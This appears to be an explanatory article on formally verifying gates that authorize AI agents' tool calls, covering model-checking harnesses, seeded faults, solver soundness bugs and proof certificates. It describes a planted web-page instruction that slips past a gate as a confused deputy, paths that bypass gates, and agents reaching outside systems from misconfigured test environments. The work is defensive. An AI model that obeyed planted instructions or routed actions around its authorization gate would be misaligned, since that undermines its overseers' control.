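The median check covered 98 percent of the lines it could reach, but coverage of whole projects is much lower. The projects have between 35 and 12,570 functions, and the checks covered at most 264 functions in any one project. The covered share tends to be smaller in larger projects, which is another reason to keep a gate small.

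Developers mostly accept the tool's defaults. Nearly all the default checks were on, compared with about half of the optional ones in CBMC projects and none in Kani projects. Most projects also define their own properties, usually about a function's result. Only one of the 24 projects specifies how a function's inputs should change stored data, the kind of property a gate with a counter or quota needs.

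The researchers found mistakes in the specifications of 35 harnesses, and 34 of these harnesses still passed. One is in x86_64, a Rust library for low-level hardware features. The harness has to separate addresses that should cause a panic (a deliberate stop) from those that shouldn't. Its condition for a panic is that the address differs from A or from B, which is true of every address because A and B are different. The check of the normal case assumes that this condition is false, so it covers no inputs.

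Three other harnesses use an assignment where they need a comparison. In C, assert(d = 3) sets d to 3 and then passes. A reachability check would expose the x86_64 mistake, and a seeded fault would expose the assignment. Coverage reports also help, because the researchers looked into checks with low coverage and found eight in which the run ended before reaching the intended assertions.

The study compares its figures with those in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, a paper from the 2026 software engineering conference ICSE on how well checks of individual functions find memory errors. Two researchers worked on both studies. The harnesses in the ICSE study, which its researchers developed systematically, average 20 lines and five assumptions. Those in the 24 projects average 10 or 11 lines and, where they have any assumptions, two or three. It is unclear whether the projects' developers needed less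 or left things out to save effort. The newer study also warns, citing the ICSE study, that low bounds and overly restrictive stand-ins for other functions can hide real defects.

### Seeded faults in a gate for subgoals

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* seeds faults in an agent's gate, which checks each new subgoal against the approved task, then checks each action again before it takes effect. Long-running agents break a task into subgoals and revise them as they work, and a revised plan can reach a forbidden result through calls that are each permitted. For example, an agent may be allowed to select an unreviewed version of a program and to send customers' traffic to the selected version, but only allowed to do both if it records a review in between.

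The exhaustive search of the gate's model found no violation. To test whether the search could find one, the researchers made 13 variants of the model, each with one defect, and the search produced a counterexample for every variant. The clean result is therefore not empty for those defects, but the researchers chose them and may have overlooked others.

The implemented gate was tested on 48 pairs of workflows. In each pair, one workflow drifts outside the approved task and the other is a legitimate version of the same work. The gate stopped all 48 drifting workflows and completed all 48 legitimate ones, so it did not pass the test by refusing everything.

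The researchers also altered the gate's records in 2,692 ways to test a separate program that audits them. In 1,631 of these cases they recomputed the records' hashes after the change, so the auditing program couldn't detect it just by noticing a wrong hash. The program rejected every altered record. Any seeded fault needs the same precaution, because a check that fails for an unrelated reason provides no evidence about the property.

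### A requirement that nobody wrote

Seeded faults can show that a check tests a requirement properly, but not that a requirement is missing. *Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) reports such a gap in its own design, a gate for an AI system (the "student") that learns from teachers. The student may call tools and export data if a teacher has granted a permit, and only teachers may change the policy. The gate receives evidence about who made each request and where the instruction came from. Each piece of evidence is confirmed, refuted, unknown or contradictory.

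Drechsler and Plump proved six invariants:

| Invariant | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Authorization | A tool call or export without a valid permit for that actor and operation |
| Single use | Using a permit twice |
| Explicit flow | Sending confidential data to a public destination |
| Policy integrity | A policy change by anyone but a teacher with confirmed identity and source |
| Version binding | A permit that stays active after the policy has changed |
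| Conservative gate | An action for which any required check is unknown or contradictory |

They then compiled the gate's unmodified C code into a search program that tried a wide range of valid and invalid events in every state it could reach, within limits such as four policy versions. The search found no violation across 6,262 states and 72,329,329 transitions.

The same search found 21,708 transitions in which the gate allowed a tool call or export although the source of the instruction was unconfirmed. Suppose a student with a valid permit reads a web page with a planted instruction and requests the tool call that the instruction describes. The request carries the student's identity, role and permit, so the gate allows it. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of a less trusted party. The email attack that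 FORGE blocks has the same form.

None of the six invariants forbids this. The last one rejects unknown evidence, but the gate checks the source only for policy changes. For a tool call, that check is inactive, and an inactive check counts as confirmed.

Drechsler and Plump repaired the gap with one line of code that requires a confirmed source for tool calls and exports as well. The search then found no such transitions, and the six invariants still held. In a separate test of 384 input combinations for tool calls, the repaired gate allowed 6 instead of 24. The repair works only if another component correctly reports where each instruction came from, which Drechsler and Plump assume.

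The figure of 21,708 matters because it isn't zero. Its size depends on the limits of the search and isn't an estimate of how often attacks would succeed. Drechsler and Plump got the figure by counting a class of allowed actions that no invariant refers to. Other developers could also use a search to list the kinds of calls a gate allows, then look for any that seem wrong.

Drechsler and Plump also seeded faults in their code, and one had no effect. It removed the test of a permit's deadline, but the gate's clock already cancels expired permits. When they removed both safeguards, the search found a violation. A seeded fault that goes undetected may therefore point to a redundant safeguard rather than a weak check.

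### Specifications written by language models

Writing properties and assumptions for every function takes a lot of work, and language models can do some of it. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) present BMC-Agent, a system in which language models write a contract for each function and choose the bounds. CBMC, ESBMC or Kani then checks the function against its contract. The team includes developers of CBMC and ESBMC.

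One BMC-Agent example is a function that reads four bytes from memory without testing whether four are available. The language model first proposes a contract that the function's pointer must not be null, and the checker finds a case in which the pointer points to fewer than four bytes. No caller in the program passes such a pointer, so BMC-Agent narrows the contract to pointers with four readable bytes, and the check passes.

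Adding assume(d < 255) to the example gate's harness was the same kind of step. Narrowing a contract removes a false alarm if every caller obeys the new condition, but hides a bug if one doesn't. BMC-Agent therefore tests each counterexample in four stages:

1. It replaces the stubs with the functions' real code and tests whether the violation remains.
2. It works up through the callers, using the model checker to test whether each one can supply the values in the counterexample.
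3. A language model writes a program that tries to trigger the violation from the outermost caller, and BMC-Agent runs it.
4. Fixed rules reject known kinds of false alarm, and a language model judges whether the remaining cases could arise in the deployed system.

If a counterexample fails one of these tests, a language model can propose a narrower contract. Before accepting the proposal, BMC-Agent uses the model checker to test whether any known caller could break the new condition. In one experiment, BMC-Agent rejected 95 proposals over 611 rounds.

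This safeguard covers only the callers that BMC-Agent can observe, which is a serious limitation at the entrance to a gate. Even if every caller in today's code passes a tool number below 12, an agent under an attacker's influence may pass 12 or higher. The developer should leave the inputs at the entrance unrestricted and let BMC-Agent infer contracts only for the gate's internal functions. Sun and colleagues also warn that checking a program's internal callers doesn't establish what outside callers will do.

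BMC-Agent checked 600 functions from VibeOS, an operating system written with substantial help from language models. It reduced 3,670 raw counterexamples to 43 reports, of which manual review confirmed 21. FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, produced 120 reports, with 20 confirmed. But BMC-Agent found no cases where the code broke a documented rule or did things in the wrong order, while FM-Agent found six. Faults in a gate's logic may well be of this kind.

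BMC-Agent has also found bugs in established software. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the 42 fixes the team proposed. The team confirmed 68 more defects in eleven other projects.

Those figures measure how well the system finds bugs, not how reliable its clean verdicts are. The best evidence on reliability comes from 29 Linux driver tasks, each with a known reachable error. Using CBMC, BMC-Agent found 18 of the errors, while CBMC alone found 10. BMC-Agent left the other 11 tasks undecided and declared none of the 29 safe. But the tasks came with the property already written, so they don't test whether a language model would write the right one.

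### Wrong answers from the solver

Even with a perfect harness, the checker will report a faulty gate as clean if the solver wrongly answers UNSAT. Researchers call this error a soundness bug. A SAT answer comes with a solution that anyone can test, but an UNSAT answer without a proof includes nothing to inspect.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports several wrong UNSAT answers from widely used solvers. One formula describes a set that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but Z3 returned UNSAT in its default configuration. Two bit-vector solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, also gave wrong UNSAT answers because they misread a construct that defines several names at once. A later version of Bitwuzla fixes this.

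Fuzzing can find soundness bugs. A program generates many formulas, gives them to the solver, and compares each answer with an independent one, obtained from a second solver or, for small formulas, by trying every possible value. Philipp used both methods in his own tests and cites earlier fuzzing that found dozens of soundness bugs, most of them in Z3.

The example gate needs only simple operations on 8-bit numbers, while Philipp's wrong answers came from more unusual formulas. In the 24 projects described above, 34 faulty harnesses passed, so a mistake in the harness is probably a greater risk for most gates than a wrong answer of this kind.

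### Proof certificates

A solver can back up an UNSAT answer with a certificate, a proof that a much simpler program can check. Take these four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

In a format called LRAT, the certificate adds two more steps. Step 5 adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2, because if x were false, clause 1 would require y to be true and clause 2 would require y to be false. Step 6 derives a contradiction and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4, because once x is true, clause 3 requires y to be true and clause 4 requires y to be false.

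The certificate checker only follows the citations in the certificate and doesn't repeat the solver's search, which may have taken hours. The checker can therefore be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

Ordinary certificate checkers can have bugs. Philipp found that one accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable, even though the final step cited nothing. Another checker read −010 as −8 because it treated the leading zero as a sign of base 8. A valid certificate can also belong to the wrong problem. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier statements, so it found a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn one and printed a correct proof of it.

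In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote certificate checkers together with machine-checked proofs that the checkers accept only valid certificates. For most formats, they wrote two checkers, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and one in Rust. They proved the Rust version correct with Verus, a verifier that relies on Z3. Philipp then certified all 3,726 of Z3's answers from the verification of 20 pieces of Rust code, including the checkers. Certifying the answers took about as long as the verification. All of that code came from the project or from his earlier work, so the share of answers that can be certified may be lower for other code.

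Since CBMC normally uses a SAT solver, LRAT certificates could in principle cover its UNSAT answers too.

### What certificates leave to trust

A certificate doesn't show that the formula describes the program. Philipp's list of what his project still trusts includes Isabelle's core, several compilers, the code that reads the formulas, the part of Verus that translates Rust, and the specifications. He knows of three errors in the Rust translation. Each makes Verus accept a false statement about the program, even though Z3's answer is correct for the formula it receives and the certificate is valid.

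For a CBMC user, the corresponding risk is an error in the translation from C to equations. Running a second checker helps, but ESBMC is a fork of CBMC and may share its errors.

Philipp also seeded faults in the tools that control his agents' work. Those tools initially accepted all seven kinds of vacuous test he tried, including a skipped test and a file compared with itself. Another change made a verified checker print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. This was possible because the checker's own correctness proof didn't cover the code that prints the verdict. Philipp fixed these gaps, and the same attacks then failed, although new variants might still succeed.

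### Paths around the gate

A checked gate provides no protection on a path that avoids it. Like FORGE's guarantee, the theorem in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* holds only if every protected action passes through the gate. It also assumes that the gate checks the same action that runs. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents had reached real outside systems from misconfigured test environments.

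A developer can reduce this risk by storing the passwords and keys for outside services where only the gate can use them. Then an agent that finds another route to the email service can't log in. The developer should also try to reach each tool without the gate, because a proof about the gate's code can't reveal an open network connection.

### Calls that overlap

Drechsler and Plump's search handles one event at a time, as the example gate's harness does. Their proof assumes that checking an action and carrying it out are a single step. If the deployed gate separates the two, a teacher could revoke a permit after the check and the action would still go ahead.

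The simplest remedy is to process calls one at a time, which makes the assumption true but may slow the agent down. The gate for subgoals uses reservations instead. When it approves an action, it reserves that exact action and records the current versions of the policy and the relevant data. Just before the action runs, the gate checks the versions again and cancels the reservation if any have changed.

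Five of the 48 drifting workflows relied on out-of-date approvals. The gate suspended all five, but a comparison gate that had the full history of actions and did not check version numbers let them through.

### Compilers and version drift

The checker analyzes source code, but the computer runs what the compiler produces. If the example gate's counter were a 32-bit signed integer, the C language wouldn't define what happens when it passes its maximum, and an optimizing compiler may assume it never does. A checker that assumes the counter wraps around could then reach a verdict about behavior the compiled gate doesn't have. Turning on the overflow check exposes this problem if the search reaches the overflow. The practical remedy for errors in the compiler itself is to test the compiled gate.

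The gate and the tools also change. FreeRTOS, one of the projects in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, still uses CBMC 5.95.1, so it lacks some checks that version 6.0 made standard. Rewriting a gate can change its behavior, as the nine differences in the Unfireable Safety Kernel showed.

Philipp's project now rejects any change to a certificate checker unless a report for that exact version shows that every query passed. Previously, the project's agents ran the validation only because their instructions required it. A developer could apply the same rule to a gate and rerun the check, its reachability tests and its seeded faults whenever the gate, the policy, the harness or the model checker changes. The median time per check was 0.62 seconds, so most of the projects in the study could do this at every change.
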